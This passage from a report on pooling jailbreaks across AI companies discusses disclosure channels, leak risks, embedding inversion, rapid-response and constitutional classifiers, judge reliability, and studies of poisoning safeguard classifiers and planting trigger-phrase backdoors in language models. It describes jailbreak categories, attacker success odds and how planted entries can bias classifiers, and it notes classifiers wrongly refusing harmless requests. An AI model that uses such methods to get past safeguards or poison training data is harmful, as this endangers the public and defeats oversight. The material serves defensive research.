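With open access, withholding leaves a company 3 units better off in every row. If all six companies withhold for this reason, the pool is empty and each gets 0, although each would have gained 2 if all had contributed.

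If only contributors get access, contributing is worthwhile once at least four others do it. But the first contributor loses 3 units, so an empty pool stays empty unless the members start together or someone accepts a loss at first. If clear antitrust guidance and better confidentiality cut what a company loses by contributing from 3 units to 1.5, it needs only two other contributors to come out ahead.

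Known companies that deal with each other every quarter might not need a formal rule. Suppose they all stop sharing for good as soon as one of them withholds. The one that withholds gets 5 units once and then nothing, while a company that keeps contributing gets 2 units every quarter. If a company values each quarter at a fraction d of the one before, contributing is at least as good when

```
2 / (1 − d) ≥ 5,   so   d ≥ 0.6
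```

Most companies value the next quarter at much more than 60% of this one, so the threat should be enough, but only if the other members notice when a company withholds jailbreaks. A company that learns of ten jailbreaks and shares the two least embarrassing ones looks like a good member. Apart from its own staff, the people most likely to know about the other eight are the outside testers who found them, and they have often signed nondisclosure agreements.

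A minimum quota of entries would not solve this, because a member could fill it with prompts from JailbreakDB. The quota would have to count only new and serious entries, so someone would have to test and grade them. The Forum mentions no minimum contribution in its published accounts of its agreement.

The companies also differ in how much they would gain from a pool. In July 2026 Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tested the safeguards of four leading models under the same conditions. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). If each entry is worth only half a unit to a company with strong safeguards, five entries give it 2.5 units, less than the 3 it loses by taking part, and it will leave even a pool that ties access to contribution. Companies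 with weaker safeguards would gain the most, but they would also have the most flaws to admit.

### Researchers with nowhere to report

People outside the companies find many jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these people have no safe and reliable way to report them. Testing a model for harmful answers violates most developers' usage policies, and legal protections for security researchers may not apply. Publishing a powerful jailbreak could help criminals before the developer fixes it.

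Researchers found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a researcher must apply for admission and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. If the same prompt also works on another company's model, the researcher may not be free to warn that company. Such an agreement can therefore keep the jailbreaks that work on the most models out of any shared database unless the first company chooses to share them.

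Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google has argued that jailbreaks don't suit such programmes because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

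Anthropic set up a more open channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks after the government's intervention over Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies and publish the findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing and covers only Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that outside pressure, not the severity of the risk, explains why the company treats weapons jailbreaks so differently. A company could also reasonably be stricter about chemical weapons because it can't recall a published recipe.

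They want developers to make four changes now:

1. Limit non-disclosure agreements to full prompts and harmful answers, and let researchers notify governments and other affected companies.
2. Publish the rubric for grading jailbreaks and, ideally, allow appeals to an independent expert.
3. Accept reports all year and for all serious kinds of harm.
4. Share jailbreak data and fixes regularly through the Forum, and publish how much they use this channel.

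For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would accept and grade reports from vetted researchers, tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the companies a limited period to fix the problem. Researchers could then publish their work and collect a reward funded jointly by the companies. They model the clearinghouse on CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though it depends on developers choosing to respond.

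The clearinghouse would solve part of the problem in the payoff example. If a researcher reports a jailbreak to everybody at once, the affected company no longer decides whether its rivals hear about it. However, a company would still decide whether to share the jailbreaks its own staff find.

Consistent grading looks feasible, since one bounty programme already publishes its criteria. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 based on how many models and vendors a technique affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the answers are. For some topics, software checks the answer for relevant details, and 0DIN accepts submissions that score at least 70%. Researchers can use published thresholds to predict the result, but they can also adjust an answer until it passes.

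Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so both have a stake in this. Readers can still easily check their account of who accepts reports against the companies' own rules. The harder objection to answer is that their proposed clearinghouse would hold unfixed jailbreaks for every major model in one place.

### What a leak would give an attacker

Anyone who obtains a leaked jailbreak can paste it into a chatbot as a ready-made attack, while a leaked fingerprint from a spam database only helps a spammer avoid the filter.

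How much a leaked jailbreak helps an attacker depends on how hard it was to find. Davies (2025) reported in a December talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed five hours to get a model's help with biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed to find a jailbreak had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. These testers were skilled, and an amateur might never succeed. Stolen entries therefore become more valuable as safeguards improve, since one would save an attacker little work on a model that anyone can break for $300 but a great deal on one that resists experts for hours.

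Stolen jailbreaks may also work better than older ones did. The two attacks on Claude Opus 4 that Cunningham and colleagues measured made its answers much less accurate. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of different strengths and found that this loss shrinks as models become more capable. Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost 33.1% on average, but the most advanced jailbreaks caused almost no loss in the models.

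Jailbreak sellers would want a pool's entries. In June 2026 the security company ZeroFox found someone on Telegram who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all the major language models. ZeroFox didn't report testing them, so the claim may be false, but a pool's contents would let such a seller deliver what they claimed to have.

Each additional member is another place the pool could leak from. If each company has a 2% chance per year of leaking its copy, and the risks are independent, the annual chance of at least one leak is 11% with six companies (1 − 0.98^6) and 22% with twelve. The Forum's plan to include more developers would protect more models but also increase this risk. Members could reduce the damage by fixing their own models before sharing a prompt, although a prompt that also works on other companies' models would remain dangerous until those companies had fixed theirs.

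### Whether embeddings would be safer

Members could share embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, instead of the prompts. But similar texts have similar embeddings, so an attacker can tell when a guess at the prompt is getting closer, which isn't possible with a cryptographic hash.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) exploited this in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. Their software works in a loop:

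1. A language model guesses the text from its embedding.
2. The software computes the embedding of the guess.
3. A second model compares the two embeddings and corrects the guess.
4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 until the embeddings are nearly the same.

The attack recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings (a token is a word or part of a word). The attacker needs to be able to compute embeddings with the same model, which every member of a pool would have. Keeping the model secret might not be enough. Jha, Zhang and colleagues translated embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one without any matching pairs of texts, and extracted sensitive information from the result (*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, 2025).

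Jailbreaks are usually longer than 32 tokens, and those that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555. Exact recovery becomes much harder as texts get longer, and BinaryShield makes it harder still by reducing each number to one bit. A 555-token prompt has roughly 2,200 characters. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so the prompt carries about 2,200 bits, and a 1,024-bit fingerprint is too small to determine every such prompt word for word. At full precision, the same 1,024 numbers take up 32,768 bits, which could be enough in principle.

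The attacker doesn't need the exact words, though. An approximate reconstruction might reveal that the prompt hides a chemistry question in computer code, and a language model could write new versions of that trick. An attacker with stolen embeddings could also check which jailbreaks the companies already know and save the others for later.

One-bit fingerprints with random changes would therefore reduce the damage from a leak but not eliminate it. They would also be less useful to honest members, who can't test a model with a fingerprint. A pool could send the fingerprints to everyone and leave each prompt with its contributor, who would release it when another member reports a match in its traffic. This would avoid copying prompts before they are needed, but the other companies could not test their models against a prompt before the first attack.

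## 2024 to 2026: whether known jailbreaks help to stop altered ones

To stop a jailbreak that another member has reported, a company's software has to recognise the prompt when it comes back, probably reworded.

### Five ways to use a stored jailbreak

A harmless stand-in shows how the methods differ. Suppose a company wants to stop people from making its model talk like a pirate, and the pool contains the prompt "Answer every question as a pirate would". Each method would probably do the following:

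| Use of the entry | What it catches | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match on a hash | The same sentence again | Misses "Answer each question as a pirate would" |
| Text pattern, such as "answer" followed later by "as a pirate" | Both of those sentences | Misses "Talk like a buccaneer" |
| Nearest neighbour among embeddings | "Talk like a buccaneer", which has a similar meaning | May also match "How did pirates talk?" |
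| Examples shown to a safeguard classifier | New wordings that the classifier recognises as the same trick | The software has to pick the right examples |
| Retraining the classifier on machine-written variants | Versions that look quite different, perhaps in another language | Takes longer and needs harmless examples too |

The first three methods compare each new prompt with the stored ones, as a spam network does. The fourth finds the stored jailbreaks most similar to a new prompt and gives them to the classifier with the prompt. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) distinguishes two requirements of this kind of design. A few examples must be enough to stop the attack, and the search must find examples of the same attack in a large collection. In the paper's test, the search retrieved four examples from a store that began with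 50,000 harmful prompts.

In the fifth method, a language model writes hundreds of variants of the stored jailbreak, and the company trains its classifier on them. The trained classifier doesn't need to look anything up in the database.

Gill and colleagues tested how well BinaryShield, Microsoft's fingerprint for attack prompts, matches prompts by meaning. They had a language model rewrite known attack prompts, then checked whether the fingerprints of the original and rewritten versions still matched. When the model replaced ten words, BinaryShield and the older SimHash method both did almost perfectly. When it paraphrased the whole prompt, BinaryShield matched 95% of the pairs and SimHash matched 80%.

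The false matches are more of a problem. Half the test consisted of pairs of unrelated harmless prompts, and these made up 8% of BinaryShield's matches. With 1,000 attack pairs and 1,000 harmless pairs, that would mean 950 correct matches and about 83 wrong ones. If harmless prompts matched stored attacks as often as they matched each other, an ordinary prompt would match about 800 entries in a database of 10,000. Adding less random noise to the fingerprints cut the rate of false matches to about 4%, which would still be far too high for blocking. Nilsimsa also produced false matches on legitimate mail.

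Gill and colleagues designed the fingerprints for searching logs, though, not for blocking prompts. In a log of 100,000 mostly ordinary prompts, the right match came first in 79.2% of searches and was among the first five in 92.9%. An analyst can read five candidates and discard the wrong ones, but software that blocks prompts as they arrive has to act without that review.

### Rapid Response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested what a few known jailbreaks are worth. At the time, people often publicly broke new defences within hours of their release. The team therefore proposed that developers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed, watch for them and quickly block the whole class. The models in the experiment are now old, but its design resembles what a company would do with a new pool entry:

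1. The team used six known kinds of jailbreak to attack models with requests for harmful help.
2. They gave each defence one or more successful examples of each kind.
3. A language model summarised the trick in each example and wrote variants that applied it to other harmful tasks. It made 1,000 attempts for each kind.
4. The defence adapted to the examples and variants, using ordinary prompts as a check against blocking too much.
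5. The team attacked again, both with the same kinds of jailbreak on new tasks and with an altered version of each kind that the defence had not seen.

| Kind of jailbreak | How the unseen version differed |
|---|---|
| A second model keeps rewriting the request | Extra disguises for individual words |
| A request hidden inside a writing or coding task | A different kind of task |
| Instructions to change how the model treats harmful requests | A further instruction |
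| Many examples of an assistant giving harmful answers | More examples |
| Gradual escalation over several messages | Encoded messages |
| An encoded request | A different encoding |

Four of the five defences screened prompts before they reached the model. The first used text patterns that a language model had written, and the second used a simple statistical classifier based on embeddings. The third gave Llama Guard 2, Meta's safeguard classifier, the five examples most similar to the prompt, and the fourth retrained Llama Guard 2. The fifth defence added a sentence to the user's prompt to remind the model of its principles.

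Retraining the guard worked best. After one example of each kind of jailbreak, it cut the success rate of those kinds by 99.6% and of the unseen versions by 93.6%. An unseen version that had worked on 50 tasks out of 100 would now work on about three.

Text patterns did almost as well against familiar kinds of jailbreak, cutting successes more than fifteenfold after one example. They were much weaker against the unseen versions. The embedding classifier also lost much of its effect there, while the guard given similar examples held up better. The added reminder sometimes worked better on the unseen versions than on the familiar ones. Most of the defences improved with more examples.

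The machine-written variants helped the retrained guard most. When the team filled the training set by repeating the one example of each kind of attack, 12% of attacks still succeeded, counting familiar and unseen versions together. With the variants, about 1.3% did. The variants also roughly halved the success rate of attacks against text patterns and the embedding classifier. A company therefore gets much more from a database entry if it can read the prompt and write variants of it, which it can't do with a one-way fingerprint like BinaryShield's.

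Some of the variants were bad. One that Peng and colleagues published was supposed to ask for help with a weapon but asked how to make a device to warn neighbours of an emergency. If a company labels such prompts as jailbreaks, it trains its classifier to block harmless requests. A person or a second model has to check the variants the first model wrote.

### What Rapid Response cost and left untested

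All five defences made the system refuse more harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable. The smallest came from the retrained guard, whose threshold they had set so that the system would refuse as many harmless prompts in the training data as before.

This was a fairly easy test for the guard. It had trained on harmless prompts from the same collection, which the team acknowledged might explain part of its good result. WildChat's prompts had also been filtered for inappropriate content, so the test probably included few borderline questions, such as a nurse's question about fatal doses.

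The team tested the defences on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Mistral's 7B model. The method reduced successful attacks on average across all three. But the team prepared a separate defence for each model, so the experiment didn't show whether a jailbreak found at OpenAI would have helped Mistral defend its model.

It probably would have helped in this set-up, because every model had the same guard and a guard detects a jailbreak from the prompt. In practice, each company has its own guard, which misses different jailbreaks. The recipient's guard might already block a contributor's jailbreak, in which case the entry adds little.

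The researchers also chose the unseen versions themselves, and nobody studied the updated guard to find a way around it. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew how a rapid-response system worked might design jailbreaks to exploit it. In later tests, attackers could keep adjusting their prompts, and skilled people still got past strong defences, though it often took tens of hours.

### Constitutional Classifiers

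Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from written rules instead of observed attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution" that listed kinds of content to allow and to block. Anthropic's example allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model then wrote prompts and answers for every category, and software translated and paraphrased them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. The team also gave a model descriptions of known techniques and asked it to invent new attacks.

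Here the team used a known jailbreak to disguise thousands of other training examples. The classifiers generally became more robust when the team added more kinds of disguise. A pooled jailbreak is therefore most useful to a developer who trains classifiers this way if it uses a technique that the training data lacks.

The team also considered the list of harmless content essential for limiting wrong refusals, and greatly expanded it after their prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. A pool that contains only jailbreaks would lack the harmless examples this method also needs.

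The improved classifiers blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, including some that used techniques absent from their training. The model alone blocked 14%. The classifiers were also better at blocking jailbreaks and letting harmless prompts through than a general-purpose model that had 32 examples from the same training data in its instructions. This agrees with Rapid Response, where retraining a guard worked better than showing it examples. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

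Next, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking the prototype classifiers directly, and none found a universal jailbreak. However, the prototype blocked almost half of users' traffic, which made it impractical as a product. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a later version to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

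Anthropic had deliberately left the classifiers unchanged throughout the test. In normal use, it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and updated the classifiers if it found a weakness. An automatic grader also told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, an advantage a criminal would lack.

The successor that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 evaluates the answer together with the prompt. They paid people to attack four systems and counted the serious failures, meaning jailbreaks that got useful answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions:

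| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer evaluated together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| The same, in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final version's rate is based on a single failure. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for a general improvement is stronger, since the three newer systems together had eight failures, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. The comparison isn't exact, because the team changed the questions and rewards along the way. Experts outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, although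 they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

The team also tested how much learning from some attackers helps against others, using about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks they had never used in training. One classifier, which uses the protected model's internal activity, let through about 1.4% of these attacks. This is encouraging for a pooled database, but the attacks were recordings, so nobody could change a prompt after the classifier blocked it.

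### A fix for one reported technique

In the Fable 5 case of June 2026, Anthropic responded to a jailbreak that another company had found. Its new classifier was ready by 30 June, 18 days after the American government intervened.

The classifier's block rate of over 99% covers one specific technique, so it is comparable to Rapid Response's result for kinds of jailbreak the defence had seen, not for altered ones. Anthropic also described the technique as minor. Several less capable models, including ones from OpenAI and Moonshot, could find the same software vulnerabilities without the technique.

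When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead, so a false positive is less of a problem for the user than a refusal would be. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update reduced these substitutions for biology questions by about 85% in testing. Before that, users had been losing the better model's help with things like understanding symptoms and interpreting laboratory results. Anthropic says its later Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its cautious classifiers will still block some harmless requests.

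### A million harmless prompts a day

A company that compares every prompt with every stored jailbreak has a further problem, because each new entry is another chance for an accidental match. As an illustration, suppose a database holds 10,000 entries, a harmless prompt has a one in ten million chance of matching any one of them, and users send a billion prompts a day:

```
chance of matching any entry:     10,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 1/1,000
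harmless prompts blocked per day: 1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000,000
```

These numbers are invented, but the assumed rate of accidental matches is very low, roughly 1/800,000 of BinaryShield's rate in the paraphrase test. If 10,000 of the billion prompts were real jailbreaks and the database caught them all, about 99% of the blocked prompts would be harmless. To block only 1,000 harmless prompts a day, the company would need a method that makes one accidental match in ten billion comparisons.

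Adding entries to the database increases the number of harmless prompts it blocks. With an entry for each of the 114,000 prompts in *The Art of the Jailbreak*, it would block over 11 million harmless prompts a day. With one entry for each of that collection's 912 strategies instead, it would block about 91,000 a day, assuming that each of these broader entries matched no more harmless prompts than an entry for a single prompt does.

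The mistakes would also affect some users far more than others. If a popular template for job applications matched one entry, everybody who used it would be blocked. An average error rate measured on a small sample could easily miss this.

A company can keep a classifier's false positives from rising each time it adds an example and retrains by resetting the threshold afterwards, as Peng and colleagues did. The classifier may then miss more jailbreaks, and it will still produce some false positives. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flags 0.05% of exchanges, which would be 500,000 out of a billion, including any that were really harmful.

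The company could also check matching prompts more closely instead of blocking them. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the first stage sends about 5.5% of exchanges, or 55 million out of a billion, to the more accurate classifier. Another million from the jailbreak database would increase that classifier's work by less than 2%. If the classifier wrongly blocked 1% of that million, the database would cause 10,000 false positives a day instead of a million.

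### When one success is enough

A spam fingerprint network can succeed even though the first copies of a message always get through. In the earlier example, a network that reacted after 100 copies stopped 99.99% of a campaign of a million identical messages, which would ruin the spammer. But someone who wants one dangerous answer from a model needs only one attempt to work, even if every later attempt is blocked.

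Suppose a classifier has a 99% chance of blocking each attempt at a technique, independent of the other attempts. An attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, and one who tries 460 times has a 99% chance. The attempts wouldn't really be independent, since the classifier may consistently miss some wordings and catch others. That could make the attacker's search longer, but a wording that worked once would then keep working until the company noticed.

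People report spam because they didn't want it, but nobody complains about a jailbroken answer they asked for, so a developer may be slow to notice the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could detect harmful answers after sending them, and their method depends on it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes several ways to do so. Slower, more powerful classifiers look for jailbreaks in past conversations, outside researchers earn rewards for reporting them, and contractors watch public forums and black markets.

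An attacker often needs more than one answer, though. Anthropic expects that an amateur trying to make a chemical or biological weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. A universal jailbreak makes this easier, but it doesn't produce all the answers at once. In the public test of February 2025, even people who had gotten answers to seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours to get the last one.

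Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to show how an attacker's task gets harder as the number of steps grows. They assumed that an attacker gets a detailed answer to each question 60% of the time and partial information otherwise. If a project needs ten detailed answers and the attacker has one chance at each, the attacker gets all ten only 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). This figure is only an illustration, because an attacker who can retry will do much better and some questions are harder than others.

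The speed of a fix matters for such long projects. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, while a more fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to fix. A ten-day fix could interrupt a three-month project, but it would not stop somebody who needed a single answer and got it on the first day.

Software attacks may need only one good answer, such as working code for an unknown vulnerability. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that rapid response may not be enough when a single output can do serious harm. Anthropic says its protection is weaker when an attacker needs little guidance. Its draft severity scale partly accounts for this by letting the company raise a jailbreak's grade if one output is dangerous enough, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable.

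A DCC-style count misses jailbreaks like these, but it can be useful for prompts that circulate widely. Anthropic considers publicly available universal jailbreaks the most important threat to its safeguards against weapons misuse, because people who could never write one can copy it. If 50 people a day try a prompt from a forum, a company that takes one day to fix the weakness is exposed to 50 attempts, and one that takes ten days is exposed to 500. A pooled database could let other companies start on a fix sooner, and the count could help them decide which prompt to address first.

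### Accounts and conversations

An AI company usually has more information about its users than a mail server has about senders. It can see that the same account has sent 40 slightly different versions of one request, even if none of them matches a stored jailbreak. If it suspends accounts after ten blocked prompts, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have less than a 10% chance with each account and would need about ten accounts on average. A good classifier can therefore be considerably more effective if the company makes new accounts hard to get.

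If a company learns from a pool entry that a technique has worked since March, it can also search its logs for earlier uses and investigate the accounts involved. It can't take back the answers it gave, but it may be able to stop an attacker's project before the attacker has asked all the questions.

A shared prompt doesn't include this history. Someone who loses an account at one company can open one at another, where they look like any new customer. Members could share information about the person as well as the prompt, but a mistake about an innocent user would then spread from company to company.

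Accounts also allow something like DCC's whitelist. Anthropic exempts some users from its classifiers after checking their organisation, its security and its need for the information. Because an attacker could steal an exempt user's access key, Anthropic's contractors look for leaked keys on the black market. A stolen key is more dangerous than a forged "From" line because it lets the attacker past the classifiers without a jailbreak.

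Conversations are harder to match than emails. A spam email is a single message, but a jailbreak may take ten, each harmless when read alone. If the software computes a fingerprint for each message, it may have nothing suspicious to store. If it computes one for the whole conversation, it includes the model's replies, which usually differ even when two attackers type exactly the same words, so the fingerprint varies as if the attacker had added a hash buster.

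Software could ignore the replies and fingerprint only what the user wrote, but an attacker who adapts to each reply will write something different every time. A classifier that reads the conversation as it develops doesn't depend on repeated wording. Cunningham and colleagues found that attacks that split a question into scattered fragments often became detectable only after the model began to assemble them in its answer. A database that checked only the incoming prompt would have run its check before then.

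## 2024 to 2026: false and planted entries in jailbreak data

A stored jailbreak is useful only if it does what its contributor says. Some entries are wrong because a researcher or an automated judge made an honest mistake. An attacker could also plant entries that damage the classifiers companies train on them.

### Jailbreaks that never worked

One published jailbreak consisted of translating harmful questions into Scots Gaelic, and its inventors reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4. Their example was a cut-off answer that seemed to begin bomb-making instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues repeated the test in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) and read the full answers, which were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

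Many earlier studies had counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a success. The StrongREJECT judge, a language model with a scoring guide, also rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1:

```
score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2
```

StrongREJECT scores an answer close to zero if it agrees to help but says nothing useful. Five people rated 1,361 answers. On average, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases scored these answers 0.48 above the human ratings, while StrongREJECT scored them 0.01 above. The team then used StrongREJECT to test 37 jailbreak methods, and only two averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o.

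Other entries are correct but apply to only one model. Chao and colleagues tested the most popular prompt from JailbreakChat on their 100 harmful tasks. It worked on 90% of the tasks with the open model Vicuna and on none with Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The researchers thought OpenAI had probably blocked the prompt because it was so popular. A pool entry therefore needs a date as well as the name of the model.

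### Judges that disagree

Automated judges still differ widely on how many answers they count as successful jailbreaks. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judges the same 900 answers and the same instructions. One judge counted 1.0% as successful and another 24.8%. On a second set of 900 answers, Llama 3.1 8B found no successes and Claude Opus 5 found 179. Llama still agreed with the study's reference judge on 78% of that set, because most of the answers were refusals.

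The smaller judges often labelled a harmful answer "evasive" when it was written as a story or a history lesson, a disguise many jailbreaks use. Human ratings of a small sample suggested a success rate of about 27% for the first set, higher than any of the eight judges reported.

Judges also make the opposite mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined 6,642 answers that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. One judge had already been wrong about most of the answers, so they were unusually hard to judge, and the result doesn't mean that judges misread half of all answers.

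Such mistakes most inflate the apparent success of attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, an attack that makes 10,000 attempts will seem to succeed about ten times even if the model never helps. Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

A better judging method does help. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six methods, five of them running on the same language model. One test set contained 330 answers that were not refusals, 73 of which people had labeled as successes. JailbreakBench's method judged about 85.5% of the answers correctly, but calling every answer a failure would have been correct for about 78%. About a third of the answers that JailbreakBench's method flagged as successes were failures.

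The best method, JADES, divides a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It was right 95.2% of the time on this set. That result is more convincing than JADES's similar lead on its own creators' set, because a competing method's creators assembled this one.

*MultiBreak* (2026) found that the success rates from two recent judges differed by about 30% for the same jailbreaks on some models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tries to standardise everything from running the prompts to grading the answers. Until companies agree on such a standard, a pool should store the model's answer with each entry so that members can regrade it.

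### How an attacker could get an entry into a pool

Nobody has publicly documented the poisoning of a real jailbreak pool. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the Frontier Model Forum's exchange is closed and its members publish nothing about false entries.

The simplest harm would be wasted effort. If a contributor adds 1,000 worthless entries and a member's staff spend ten minutes on each, they lose about four working weeks. A careless company could do this by uploading the output of a program that generates jailbreaks.

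An attacker can plant an entry without joining the pool. Developers collect jailbreaks from their own traffic, so the attacker can use a specially written one on a member's chatbot and wait for the company to notice. The company may then share it in good faith, just as honest users reported the spam that poisoned SpamBayes. That one prompt could then affect every member's classifier.

### Forced false positives

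Attackers can make a safeguard classifier block harmless prompts without touching its training data. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) used software to search for short text that triggers these blocks. Adding about 30 characters to harmless prompts made Llama Guard 3, a Meta safeguard classifier, block over 97% of them.

The attacker has to get this text into another person's prompts, for instance by tampering with a template that the person's software adds automatically. The search also worked best when the attacker had the classifier's internal parameters, which Meta publishes. Without them, the best attack made GPT-4o refuse 15.5% of harmless prompts, and text found using Llama Guard 3 made it refuse only 0.7%.

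The team also poisoned the training of two chat models, but not of a safeguard classifier. After training on ten examples of the assistant refusing a harmless request, GPT-3.5 refused 57% of harmless prompts and GPT-4o refused 2%.

### Poisoning a classifier through its jailbreak examples

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to a poisoned jailbreak pool in *Rapid Poison*. They attacked Rapid Response, a method in which a language model writes variants of each new jailbreak to train a classifier. They trained Llama Guard 4 on 3,000 harmless prompts and about 3,000 variants of 900 jailbreaks. Eighteen of those jailbreaks contained hidden instructions that made the model write harmless prompts of a kind the attacker had chosen, which the system then labelled as jailbreaks. These mislabelled prompts made up at most 1% of the training data.

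| Harmless prompts the attacker wanted blocked | Share blocked | Share of other harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---:|---|
| Exam questions on one subject (average of five subjects) | 77.8% | 4.7% of questions on other subjects |
| Exam questions in the data format JSON | 100% | Up to 8% in other formats |
| Prompts that mention ChatGPT | 95–98% | Up to 19% of prompts that mention Claude |
| Programming tasks | 100% | 0% of general conversations |

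The effect ranged from 47% for high-school biology to 98% for professional law. The result for product names is particularly relevant to a pool whose members compete, because a dishonest member could try to make other companies' classifiers block questions about a rival's product.

Huang and colleagues also created a hidden weakness in the classifier that let harmful prompts through. They planted examples that lacked a theme found in a few of the harmless examples, and the classifier learned to treat the theme as a sign of safety. In one test, it missed 87% of harmful requests that included the theme, compared with 6% without poisoned training data. It also missed 55% of jailbreaks of a kind it had been trained to detect. Anyone who tested the classifier without the theme could easily overlook the problem.

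The team tried two defences. In the first, a language model checked each jailbreak before the system wrote variants of it. The model missed 10.3% of the planted jailbreaks and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the others. At that rate, an attacker would have to submit about 175 planted jailbreaks to get 18 through, which would make the attack much easier to notice but wouldn't prevent it.

The second defence used a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes. When this model wrote the variants, the share of law questions blocked fell from 98% to 0%. But the team had used fixed, handwritten instructions, and other researchers have defeated the same model with instructions adapted to it.

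These experiments used Meta's and Google's models, not any company's actual safeguards, but Anthropic's safeguards do use a form of Rapid Response. Before publishing, the team notified the developers it thought were affected.

### How little planted data is enough

Research on language models gives a pool's members little reason to rely on thousands of honest entries to offset a few planted ones, although this research doesn't test safeguard classifiers.

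The largest study concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported on 72 models they had trained from scratch, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training data. The documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

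Planting 250 documents made models of every size tested write gibberish after the phrase, but 100 were not enough. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For that largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The attack's success depended on the number of planted documents, and hardly at all on their share of the total.

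The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage that uses far fewer examples. They trained models to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase was present, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. If classifiers behave the same way, adding honest entries to a pool won't make a fixed number of planted ones harmless.

In a smaller test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the hidden behaviour. The study didn't establish whether behaviour planted during pretraining would survive safety training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) later found that such behaviour could survive several stages of otherwise clean training.

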